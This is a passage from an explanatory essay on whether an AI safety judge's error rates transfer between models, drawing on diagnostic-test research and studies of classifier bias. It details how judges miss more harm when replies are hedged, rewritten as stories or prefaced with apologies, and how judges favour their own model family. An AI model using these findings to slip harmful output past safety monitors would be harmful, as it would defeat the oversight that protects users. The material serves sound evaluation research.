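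In an appendix, Lee and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently across data sets. It can also fail if a feature affects the judge in the same way but becomes more or less common. The word "explosive" affects the crude judge in the same way in both models' replies, but sensitivity still falls by more than half because the word has become less common.

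### The condition in each diagram

The two diagrams in the previous section lead to different conclusions about whether sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The true label is a judgment about the finished reply in the text-first diagram, but it represents the model's decision to comply in the label-first diagram.

In the text-first diagram, conditioning on the true label leaves the route S → text → verdict open. Knowing that a reply is harmful narrows down what the text might contain, but the model's identity is still relevant to the verdict. Conditioning on the full text blocks the route. "Same judge, same prompt" therefore makes the verdict independent of the model only once the text is fixed, which has little practical use because two models almost never write the same reply.

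In the label-first diagram, conditioning on the decision blocks the route S → decision → text → verdict. Van Amsterdam proves the matching result for medical tests. Sensitivity depends only on how symptoms are distributed among people with the disease, and specificity only on how they are distributed among people without it. If moving to another clinic changes how common the disease is but not either distribution, both rates stay the same at every threshold for calling a test positive.

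Lee and colleagues' assumption would therefore follow from the label-first diagram if switching models affected only the decision. But a new model usually also writes differently once it has decided, so the diagram needs a second arrow, from S directly to the text. This arrow reopens the route S → text → verdict, regardless of what happens to the decision. van Amsterdam excludes such arrows from the definition of a change in case-mix (the mix of patients seen in a given setting) and notes that when one is present, we can't infer anything about performance in the new setting from the old data and the diagram alone. An evaluator who prefers the label-first diagram still has to argue that both models write in much the same way once they have decided to comply.

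Medical researchers worked out most of this long before language models existed. *Causal Modeling to Estimate Sensitivity and Specificity of a Test When Prevalence Changes* (Choi, 1997) compares three kinds of test. Sensitivity and specificity are constant when the disease causes the test result. They change with how common the disease is when the test measures a risk factor that causes the disease, or when the disease and the test result only share a cause. A safety judge in the text-first diagram is the third kind, because the text causes both the label and the verdict, and neither affects the other.

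A study of skin photographs shows how easily a reasonable label-first diagram can gain the unwanted arrow. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a classifier on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They treated the skin condition as a cause of the photograph. They then used statistical tests to check whether the change of country affected the patients' ages and sexes, the frequency of each condition among similar patients, and the photographs of similar patients with the same condition. It affected all three. For example, among women over 65 with one diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 point to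 nearly 13. The data met none of the independence conditions that would have kept the classifier equally fair.

A disease determines how a photograph looks more strongly than a yes-or-no decision determines what a chatbot writes, yet photographs of the same disease still differed. An evaluator should therefore expect two models' replies to differ even when both made the same decision, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

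### Adjusting for a feature that differs

If the evaluator can name and record the feature that differs, the previous section's transport formula for recorded features may still give the new sensitivity. With W for the feature, Se(w) for model A's sensitivity on each kind of reply and a star for quantities that belong to model B, it reads

Se\* = Σ_w Se(w) · P\*(w | Y = 1).

The formula requires V to be independent of S given Y and W. This means that, among harmful replies with the same W, the judge must flag the same share from either model. Specificity has a formula of the same form, using rates and frequencies among harmless replies.

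Suppose a judge catches 95% of plain harmful replies but only 75% of hedged ones, which surround the same instructions with disclaimers and doubts. In the calibration model, 10% of harmful replies are hedged, so sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93. The new model hedges 60% of its harmful replies, so sensitivity falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83. The same judge, unchanged, now misses 17% of harmful replies instead of 7%.

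The resulting error is hard to notice. If specificity is 0.95 on both models and 10% of the new model's replies are harmful, the judge flags 12.8% of all replies. Correcting with the old sensitivity gives a harm rate of 8.9%, which is too low but believable. Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with an observed rate, which can expose a bad assumption, but the old sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 are compatible with the 12.8% observed here.

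The weights are easy to get wrong because the formula needs the share of model B's harmful replies that are hedged, and nobody has labelled which replies are harmful. Without labels, a simple program could only count hedges across all of model B's replies. If model B hedges 60% of its harmful replies and 5% of its harmless ones, and 10% of its replies are harmful, then 10.5% of all its replies are hedged. An evaluator who used 10.5% as the weight instead of 60% would calculate a sensitivity of 0.93 and conclude that nothing had changed. Counting hedges among the flagged replies doesn't solve the problem, because the judge misses hedged replies more often and the flags include false alarms.

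This mistake is easy to copy from medicine. *Generalizing and Transporting Diagnostic Test Performance to a Target Population* (Zhong, Dai and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster from the cancer-testing company GRAIL, proposes an adjusted sensitivity that averages over the characteristics of everyone in the population, not just those with cancer. This average describes how the test would perform if cancer risk didn't depend on age or smoking, but the Rogan–Gladen correction needs the sensitivity among the cases that actually occur. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each kind of reply separately and then combining the results, so that the unseen weights aren't needed.

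The calibration set must also contain enough replies of each kind. With 100 harmful replies from model A, only about 10 would be hedged, so the sensitivity of 0.75 on hedged replies would have a standard error of about 14 points. Giving those 10 replies a weight of 60% makes the 95% interval for the new sensitivity roughly 0.83 plus or minus 0.16. If the evaluator had collected 50 hedged and 50 plain replies instead, the margin would be about 0.08. The evaluator can't adjust for a kind of reply that model A never produced.

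Finally, W has to capture every difference between the models that affects the verdict. If model B also writes longer replies, and the judge misses more harm in longer replies, then adjusting for hedging alone does not correct for the effect of length. Omitting a feature can matter a lot or very little. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of heart disease, where a patient's body mass index can affect both the chance of disease and the electrocardiogram used to detect it. The researchers simulated two cases in which the link between disease and reading stayed fixed within each group of patients and only the sizes of the groups changed. In one, the reading meant opposite things in the two groups, and a predictor that ignored the group did worse than guessing once one group's share rose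 from 40% to more than 80%. In the other, ignoring the group made almost no difference.

### Why precision does not carry over instead

Some evaluators might prefer to reuse precision, because it seems to convert the number of flagged replies directly into the number of harmful ones. This requires the reverse condition, that Y is independent of S given V. Among flagged replies, and separately among passed ones, knowing which model wrote a reply must not help predict its true label.

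When the harm rate changes, the two conditions conflict. Dividing the share of correct flags, Se·π, by the share of false alarms, (1 − Sp)(1 − π), gives the odds that a flagged reply is harmful:

precision / (1 − precision) = [Se / (1 − Sp)] · [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on sensitivity and specificity. In the first section's example, it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. That example had 140 harmful replies to 1,560 harmless ones, and multiplying these odds by 18 gives the table's ratio of 126 correct flags to 78 false alarms. If the likelihood ratio stays the same and the harm rate rises, precision rises too. The main exception is a judge that never flags a harmless reply, since its precision is 100% at any harm rate.

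If precision is held fixed instead, the error rates change. In the same example, 62% of flagged replies and 0.9% of passed replies were harmful. Suppose those two shares stayed the same while the harm rate rose from 8.2% to 30%. The judge would have to flag 48% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.74. An evaluator can assume that either the error rates or precision will carry over, but assuming both is nearly always a mistake when the harm rate has changed.

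Recording more features of the replies may not make precision carry over to a new model. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses selection diagrams to look for sets of features from which predictions carry over to a new setting. No such set exists when a selection node points at the variable being predicted. In the label-first diagram, this happens when the new model has a different tendency to comply.

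In the text-first diagram, there is no general reason to expect either precision or the error rates to carry over to a new model. Precision seems more likely to, because careful readers give the same text the same label whichever model wrote it, but very different texts can get the same verdict. Flagged replies include both blatant recipes and harmless safety warnings, and a new model can produce them in different proportions. Precision would stay the same only if all flagged replies were equally likely to be harmful, and likewise all passed replies.

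### What medicine says about choosing between them

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, study the same choice for markers that predict a future illness. They use a sufficient-component-cause model, in which particular combinations of causes always produce the outcome. Their running example is loosely based on Alzheimer's disease and APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of it. In the model, a person develops the disease if they have a set of causes that every case requires, plus either the variant or an alternative cause. The marker's false positives are people who have the variant but lack the required causes, and its false negatives are people without the variant who develop the disease through an alternative cause.

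In the original population, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have the required causes and 15% have an alternative cause, which gives a disease rate of 10.9%. In the new population, the shares are 30%, 40% and 20%, and the disease rate is 17.6%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues ask how well someone who knew only the new disease rate could predict the marker's performance. Negative predictive value, in the last column, is the share of people without the marker who stay free of the disease.

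| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original population | 0.690 | 0.804 | 0.300 | 0.955 |
| New population, true values | 0.682 | 0.782 | 0.400 | 0.920 |
| Prediction if precision and negative predictive value carry over | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.300 | 0.955 |
| Prediction if sensitivity and specificity carry over | 0.690 | 0.804 | 0.429 | 0.924 |
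| Prediction if all three causes become more common by the same odds ratio | 0.703 | 0.757 | 0.382 | 0.923 |

All three predictions are wrong, but keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed is a fair approximation here, with errors of about one and two points, while keeping precision fixed misses by ten. The last row shows a new method that Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose for cases where nobody knows which causes have changed. It comes closest on precision. Besides this one invented example, they simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of change, and no method was best throughout. Precision and negative predictive value carried over perfectly when only the marker became more or less common, but sensitivity and specificity did not carry over perfectly in any pattern. When all the causes tended to rise and fall together, which the researchers consider likely to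 be common, the new method did best, followed by keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed, then keeping the predictive values fixed.

These numbers concern prognostic markers and do not transfer to safety judges. A gene variant helps cause the disease it predicts, whereas a judge's verdict does not make a reply harmful. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a causal analysis by van Amsterdam, who separates prognosis from diagnosis by the direction of causation. In prognosis, present characteristics such as age and cholesterol affect a future outcome. A different mix of patients then changes sensitivity and specificity, but a well-calibrated model's predicted risks remain correct for each type of patient. In diagnosis, the outcome affects the patient's characteristics, so a different mix of patients makes the predicted risks wrong but does not change sensitivity and specificity.

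There is some evidence that real medical models follow this pattern. Van Amsterdam reanalysed a review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, using 1,170 later studies that had tested the models on new patients. He compared each model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, in the original and later studies. The relative change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the later studies tested diagnostic models, and the data didn't allow a similar comparison of predicted risks. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges reviews in which the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests do vary with how common the disease is.

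According to van Amsterdam, if an audit finds that a judge's sensitivity, specificity and precision all match across two models, this suggests that the two settings hardly differed. Stable sensitivity and specificity are better evidence of robustness when precision has changed, because the judge has then faced a real difference between the settings.

For diagnostic tests, Sadatsafavi and colleagues reverse their model, and this version suits a safety judge much better. The test is positive if certain required conditions are met and either the disease or an alternative trigger is present. For a judge, an alternative trigger might be talk of toxic gas in a harmless warning, and a required condition might be wording plain enough for the judge to recognise the harm. If these factors are independent of one another and of the true label, sensitivity is the share of replies that meet the required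 conditions. The false-alarm rate is that share multiplied by the share with a trigger. Both rates stay the same only if triggers and required conditions are equally common in the two AI models' replies. If one model hedges more, its replies meet the required conditions less often, and if it gives more safety warnings, its replies contain more triggers. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this a strong requirement and suggest that it explains why sensitivity and specificity tend to vary between populations.

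The table sorts the possible changes by what an evaluator can keep. Each row assumes that nothing else has changed.

| What changed between the models | Which rates transfer | What the evaluator must measure |
|---|---|---|
| How often replies are harmful, with the same mix of replies under each true label | Sensitivity and specificity, but not precision | Only the new flagged rate |
| A feature that has no effect on the verdict | Sensitivity and specificity | Whether the judge really ignores that feature |
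| A recorded feature that affects the verdict, such as hedging | Sensitivity and specificity for each kind of reply, but not overall | How common each kind is among the new model's harmful replies and among its harmless ones |
| The way harmless replies are written | Sensitivity | Specificity on the new model |
| The way harmful replies are written | Specificity | Sensitivity on the new model |
| Several features that affect the verdict, some of them unrecorded | None | Both rates, on human-labelled replies from the new model |
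| The labelling rule | None | Both rates, after people relabel the calibration replies under the new rule |
| The judge itself | None | Both rates, by running the changed judge on the calibration replies, with no new human labels |

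## When the new model writes in a different style

Suppose two models give out the same dangerous information equally often, but one writes terse lists and the other writes friendly paragraphs. A judge can still have different error rates on them, through the route

S → style → verdict.

The first arrow means switching models changes the writing style, and the second means the judge's verdict depends on style as well as content. As in the text-first diagram, holding the true label fixed does not block this path.

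An evaluator can block it by recording the feature that differs and adjusting for it, as with the hedged replies in the previous section. When the models' harmful replies differ in only one feature, say whether a reply takes the form of a story, that section's formula for the change in sensitivity reduces to a product:

Se_B − Se_A = [Se(story) − Se(other)] · [Pr(story | Y = 1, B) − Pr(story | Y = 1, A)].

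Sensitivity carries over if either bracket is zero. The first depends on the judge, and is zero if the judge ignores the feature. The second depends on the two models, and is zero if they write alike in this respect.

### Rewriting the same replies

To measure how style alone affects a judge's error rates, researchers have to change a reply's style without changing its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) did this by having a language model rewrite existing replies. These came from a set of 300 that JailbreakBench, a public test set for jailbreaks, provides for comparing judges. Three people had labelled each reply, and the majority had called 110 harmful and 190 harmless. The researchers drew 50 of each at random. They then told Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, to write three versions of each reply while keeping its meaning, keywords and information.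 One version was a list of at least three bullet points, one was in a formal news tone, and one was a story.

A rewrite can accidentally remove the harmful part, so the researchers also had people label the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 100% of the lists, 99% of the news versions and 100% of the stories. This supports leaving out the arrow from style to the true label, at least for these three styles.

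Four openly available safety classifiers then judged every version. Each cell gives the share of harmful replies that the judge missed (the false negative rate), followed by the share of harmless replies that it flagged (the false positive rate).

| Judge | Original | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
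| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

The story style had the largest effect. The HarmBench classifier missed 18 harmful replies instead of 6, which raised its false negative rate by 0.24. ShieldGemma's rate rose by 0.20 and WildGuard's by 0.10. All three also raised fewer false alarms on stories, so they were more lenient overall. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter, with three more false alarms and one fewer miss. The news tone doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses but made little difference to the other judges. Lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

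With 50 replies of each kind, a change of 0.02 is a single reply, so many of the small differences could be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are very unlikely to be due to chance. WildGuard's five extra misses are borderline, because if style made no difference, five changed verdicts would all go the same way about one time in 16.

The stories are also more ornate than a chatbot's usual prose. In the paper's example, a plain numbered list of ways for terrorists to infiltrate a government agency becomes a tale of sinister forces with the eyes of a ravenous wolf. Such rewriting may make the harmful content harder to spot, even if a careful reader still gives it the same label.

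Half of the replies in every version are harmful, so the correct estimate is always 50%. To show the effect of reusing the old error rates, the next table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each judge's flagged rate on the rewritten replies, using the sensitivity and specificity measured on the originals.

| Judge | List | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 44% | 39% | 26% |
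| ShieldGemma 9B | 53% | 45% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 52% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 49% | 49% | 41% |

The HarmBench classifier flagged 39% of the stories, which was already too low. The correction lowers this to 26% because it subtracts false alarms that the classifier no longer raises and allows for too few misses. The correction can also mislead an evaluator when the classifier improves. The classifier was more accurate on lists than on the originals, but the corrected rate is 44% because the old specificity implies more false alarms than there were.

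In a later experiment with 600 replies and eight judges, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding framing text to otherwise unchanged replies. The effect was large for some judges and negligible for others, and it varied across the models that had written the replies.

### Apologies, and judges that compare replies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose language models as judges, from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge read a request and two replies, then picked the safer reply or called a tie. The 2,303 pairs of replies covered five areas, including self-harm, misinformation and toxicity. They tried five artefacts, meaning changes that should not affect how safe a reply is: an apology at the start, a made-up source, a closing offer of further help, a longer rewording,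 and a swap in the order of the two replies.

In the first test, they paired each reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. They scored each artefact by how often the judge preferred the altered copy, minus how often it preferred the original. Apologies had by far the largest effect. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy, with scores from 39 points for Mistral Large to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo. Command R Plus scored −2, close to no preference, and Command R scored −49, so it usually judged the apologetic copy less safe.

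The second test was more realistic. The researchers took replies from two different models, altered all of one model's replies, and measured how much its win rate changed. Apologies now mattered much less. They raised the win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 1 point with Mistral Large, and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. The order of the replies mattered more, changing the win rate by up to 29 points. Made-up sources lowered the win rate by up to 8 points. Extra length and offers of help changed it by 2 points at most.

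Agreement with human labels poorly predicted which judges would resist these changes. Command R Plus, which apologies barely affected, matched the human majority on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest rate. Llama 3 70B matched it on 71%, the highest rate among the individual judges, but favoured apologetic copies by 66 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe replies in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies. Such a judge could have excellent specificity on a calibration model that apologises whenever it refuses, but raise many false alarms on a new model that declines without apologising.

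The researchers also tried panels that decide by majority vote. One panel held the larger model from each family, another held the smaller ones, and a third held only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two favoured opposite positions in the order. The third panel was the least affected by the artefacts, though apologies and order still influenced it. It agreed with people on 70% of pairs, nearly as often as the best single judge. The researchers chose its members after seeing their biases in the same tests, so its advantage would probably shrink on other data.

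A judge's pairwise preferences don't determine its error rates. Suppose a judge rates each reply's danger from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50. If an apology lowers a bomb recipe's rating from 95 to 94, the judge will always prefer the apologetic copy but still flag both, so its sensitivity will not change. If an apology lowers a borderline reply's rating from 52 to 48, the judge will miss that reply. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 points is consistent with either case.

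The preferences show that apologies affect the judge's assessment, so the diagram needs an arrow from apologies to the verdict. They also suggest that if the new model apologises more than the calibration model, most of these judges would probably miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms. Measuring the size of the change requires single-reply verdicts under the instructions that the evaluator will actually use. The effect of order disappears when a judge reads one reply at a time.

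### Whether text reveals which model wrote it

The second bracket in the formula depends on how differently the two models write. Different developers' models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

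Standardising the format barely hides which model wrote a reply. On four smaller models, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary replies, 93.0% when the models had to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text without lists or bold type. An evaluator might instead have another model rewrite every reply in a neutral style before the judge reads it, but the source can often still be identified. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% accuracy in identifying which of eight model families had written a reply. After a language model had paraphrased the replies and a program had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

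Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a text 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Modarres and colleagues told pairs of Llama models apart 61% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But they could distinguish Mistral NeMo from a smaller model derived from it almost perfectly, so a shared origin does not guarantee a shared style. Sun and colleagues' classifier had trouble detecting a change in sampling method alone, such as always choosing the most likely next token, and never got above 60% on pairs.

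*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about new versions. The researchers trained a classifier on one version from each of five families, then tested it on three later versions of each. For GPT, they trained it on text from GPT-5 and tested it on text from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and a version of GPT-5.6. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and the best earlier method fell to 72%. When the versions stayed the same but the kind of text and the instructions changed, accuracy was still 98%. A new version therefore keeps much of its family's style but can differ enough to make a classifier trained on the old one less accurate, so an evaluator should not assume that the two write alike.

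A classifier that can tell which model wrote a reply may rely on habits that the safety judge ignores, such as a favourite adverb, so its success does not prove that the judge's error rates will change. But the accuracy of the best possible classifier on harmful replies limits how much any judge's sensitivity can differ between the two models. Suppose a judge flags 90% of model A's harmful replies and 70% of model B's. Someone could guess the author of a harmful reply by answering "A" whenever the judge flags it and "B" otherwise. With equal numbers from each model, this guess would be right for 90% of A's replies and 30% of B's, or 60% overall. More generally, a gap of d in sensitivity lets someone guess correctly (1 + d)/2 of the time. If the best possible classifier were right only 60% of the time, no judge's sensitivity could differ by more than 20 points between the two models.

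By this rule, accuracies of 61% to 72% would allow gaps of roughly 22 to 44 points, and 97% would allow almost any gap. These figures are only a rough guide, because the classifiers read replies to ordinary requests and a better classifier might be more accurate. Accuracy also depends on the kind of request. Modarres and colleagues identified the family 85% of the time when the models explained something, but only 36% of the time when the models rewrote text the user supplied. Requests for harmful instructions are probably closer to requests for explanations.

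### Judges and their own model family

A prompted judge is itself a language model, often from the same developer as one of the models under test. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compare pairs of replies. No judge was given its own replies, and those from its family came from a different model. Each judge supported its own family's replies more than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

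The comparison has to hold the replies fixed in this way. In this study, the more obvious method, checking whether a judge favours its own family's replies over other families', mostly measured which replies were better. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased, although their actual preferences were equally strong.

Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, with about twice the average probability per token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This suggests that much of the preference is another case of style influencing the verdict, though it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output among equally predictable texts,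 clearly on a coding benchmark but barely on a medical one, which indicates that familiarity does not explain all of the preference.

Other studies disagree about how widespread the preference is. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' scores for individual replies with ratings from three people per reply. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own replies and those of related models higher than the human ratings would predict. Two earlier Claude models showed almost no preference for their own replies, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than predicted. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers to medical questions an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though that average includes answers from the judge model itself. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made similar adjustments for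 quality on questions in several languages and found no detectable preference in any of three families.

Most of this evidence concerns the general quality of answers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately avoided harmful requests. *MHSafeEval* (2026) comes closer to a safety judge's task. Judges from OpenAI and Google each labelled replies by eight AI counsellors as harmful or not. They agreed on 60% of the replies by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 62% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5, more than for any of the other six counsellors. If each judge had been lenient towards its own family, they should have disagreed more about those two than about the others. This is only weak evidence against such leniency, because nobody checked the labels against human ones and agreement was poor throughout.

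A safety judge favours a reply by passing it, so a judge that favours its own model family could distort comparisons between developers. Suppose an evaluator calibrates a judge on a rival developer's model and finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. On replies from its own family, the judge is more lenient, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. If 8.2% of those replies are harmful, the judge flags 9.7% of all of them. Correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the rival's model gives a harm rate of 5.6%, about a third below the true rate. If the evaluator had calibrated on the judge's own family and then tested the rival's model, the rival's model would have looked more harmful than it is.

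Reusing error rates between versions of one model family carries less risk of this problem. If the judge is equally lenient towards both versions, the error rates measured on the old version already include that leniency. The judge may not be equally lenient if the new version's style has moved closer to the judge's own or further from it.

Choosing a judge from a third developer avoids a conflict of interest, but the judge may still find the style of another developer's model familiar. When Ko and colleagues' classifier had to choose among GPT, Claude and Gemini, it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT.

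### Which differences in style matter

How much a reply's style affects a judge depends on the judge and its instructions, and it changes the error rates only if the two models differ in that style. Suppose model A never tells stories, and its replies are like the original ones in Eiras and colleagues' experiment. If model B writes 10% of its harmful replies as stories, the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity falls by about 2.4 points, a drop too small to detect given the uncertainty in most calibration sets. If model B writes half of them as stories, sensitivity falls by 12 points. Llama Guard 3's sensitivity would change little in either case, but its specificity might fall if model B also wrote harmless replies as stories.

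A warning that judges are sensitive to style therefore doesn't rule out reuse, nor does a classifier's ability to tell the two models apart. But a judge that handles lists well may still do badly on stories, so reuse needs more support than a general claim that the judge is robust.

An evaluator can estimate the first bracket without any harmful replies from the new model, by rewriting the labelled calibration replies in the new model's style and running the judge on them again. People still have to check that the labels remain correct after the rewriting, and the estimate covers only the features that the rewriting reproduces. The second bracket is harder to estimate because nobody has labelled which of the new model's replies are harmful. The weights for hedged replies are hard to estimate for the same reason.

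## When the new model's harmful replies are more or less clear-cut

Two models can write in the same style and still differ in how hard their replies are to judge. One might either refuse outright or give full instructions, while the other gives partial answers that fall close to the line between harmless and harmful. In the diagram, this difference takes the route

S → severity → verdict.

Unlike style, severity also affects the true label. But even among replies with the same label, severity can differ between models and change the judge's error rates. Medical researchers call this kind of change in a test's error rates the spectrum effect.

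### A yes-or-no label on a continuous trait

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. In the 2016 paper's example, a pregnancy test would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or just accompanying a friend, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

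Many diagnoses apply a cutoff to a continuous trait. For instance, a person has diabetes if their fasting glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A slightly inaccurate blood test will rarely misclassify someone whose true level is 4 or 15, but it will often misclassify someone at 6.9 or 7.1, so its error rates depend on how many people are close to the cutoff. In the invented example below, the test behaves identically in both populations at any given glucose level.

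| True glucose | Chance of a positive test | Share of population 1 | Share of population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 1% | 85% | 30% |
| 6 to just under 7 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 to just under 8 | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 8 or more | 99% | 1% | 30% |
| **People with diabetes** | | 5% | 50% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| **Specificity** | | 0.97 | 0.91 |

In population 1, most people with diabetes are just above the cutoff for diabetes, so the test misses more of them. In population 2, a larger share of the people without diabetes are just below the cutoff, so the test gives more false alarms.

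Brenner and Gefeller argued in 1997 that when a whole population's values shift upwards, more people cross the cutoff for disease. People above the cutoff are then further from it on average, and people below it are closer. Prevalence (how common the disease is) and sensitivity therefore rise together, while specificity falls. The shift causes both the higher prevalence and the change in error rates, rather than prevalence changing the error rates. They found that sensitivity could depend on prevalence about as strongly as precision does.

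A test's error rates can differ between two populations with the same prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When the underlying trait followed a single bell curve, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 95%. When it had two separate humps, one for healthy people and one for sick people, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%, because few people were near the cutoff. A safety judge's error rates could likewise differ between two AI models that produce harmful replies at the same rate.

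### Evidence from medical tests

Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. Each meta-analysis pooled at least ten studies of one medical test. The researchers left out studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, because that design sets the prevalence. They estimated how each test's error rates changed between the study with the lowest prevalence and the one with the highest. Sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points, and the change in at least one of them was statistically significant in eight meta-analyses (35%). In one set of studies of a scan for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

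A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in 92 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test detected a true case were 47% higher, and the odds that it cleared a person without the disease were 53% lower. At those odds ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 at low prevalence would have a sensitivity of about 0.93 and a specificity of about 0.90 at high prevalence.

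In both analyses, specificity tended to fall as prevalence rose. Sensitivity had no consistent trend in the 2013 analysis but rose with prevalence in the 2023 one. The later team suggests that earlier work may have been too small to detect the trend. The larger sample makes the 2023 result more convincing, although the team could not examine each study closely enough to establish why the error rates changed.

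In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared how well microscopy detected *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in 106 patients in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined tissue from both groups using the same protocol, and a DNA test served as the reference. The infection was almost equally common in the two groups, at 98.1% in Portugal and 93.1% in Mozambique, but the pathologists detected 96.2% of the Portuguese infections and only 66.3% of the Mozambican ones.

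The likely reason is that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria. Among the infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. This evidence is indirect, because the pathologists could not grade the density of infections they had missed, and the laboratories prepared the samples for the DNA test differently. The microscope found infection in 63.7% of the Mozambican patients. Dividing by the Portuguese sensitivity, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does when there are no false alarms, raises this only to 66%, far below the 93.1% found by the DNA test. Similar prevalence in the two places would not have revealed this error.

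Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, argue that the stable property of a test is its threshold of detection, and that sensitivity is just the share of cases above that threshold. They report the sensitivity of three tuberculosis tests in patients with many bacteria in their sputum and in patients with few. It was 97% and 69% for a test of gene activity in the immune response, 91% and 47% for a blood marker of inflammation, and 96% and 82% for an AI system that reads chest X-rays. The AI system's smaller drop suggests that a change in the mix of patients affects some tests much less than others.

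### Real differences and artefacts

A study's design can also make error rates appear to change. Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig's *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence* lists three mechanisms that change a test's performance and three artefacts that only make it appear to change. The table's last column applies each of them to safety judges.

| Mechanism in medicine | Real or artefact | Possible equivalent for a safety judge |
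|---|---|---|
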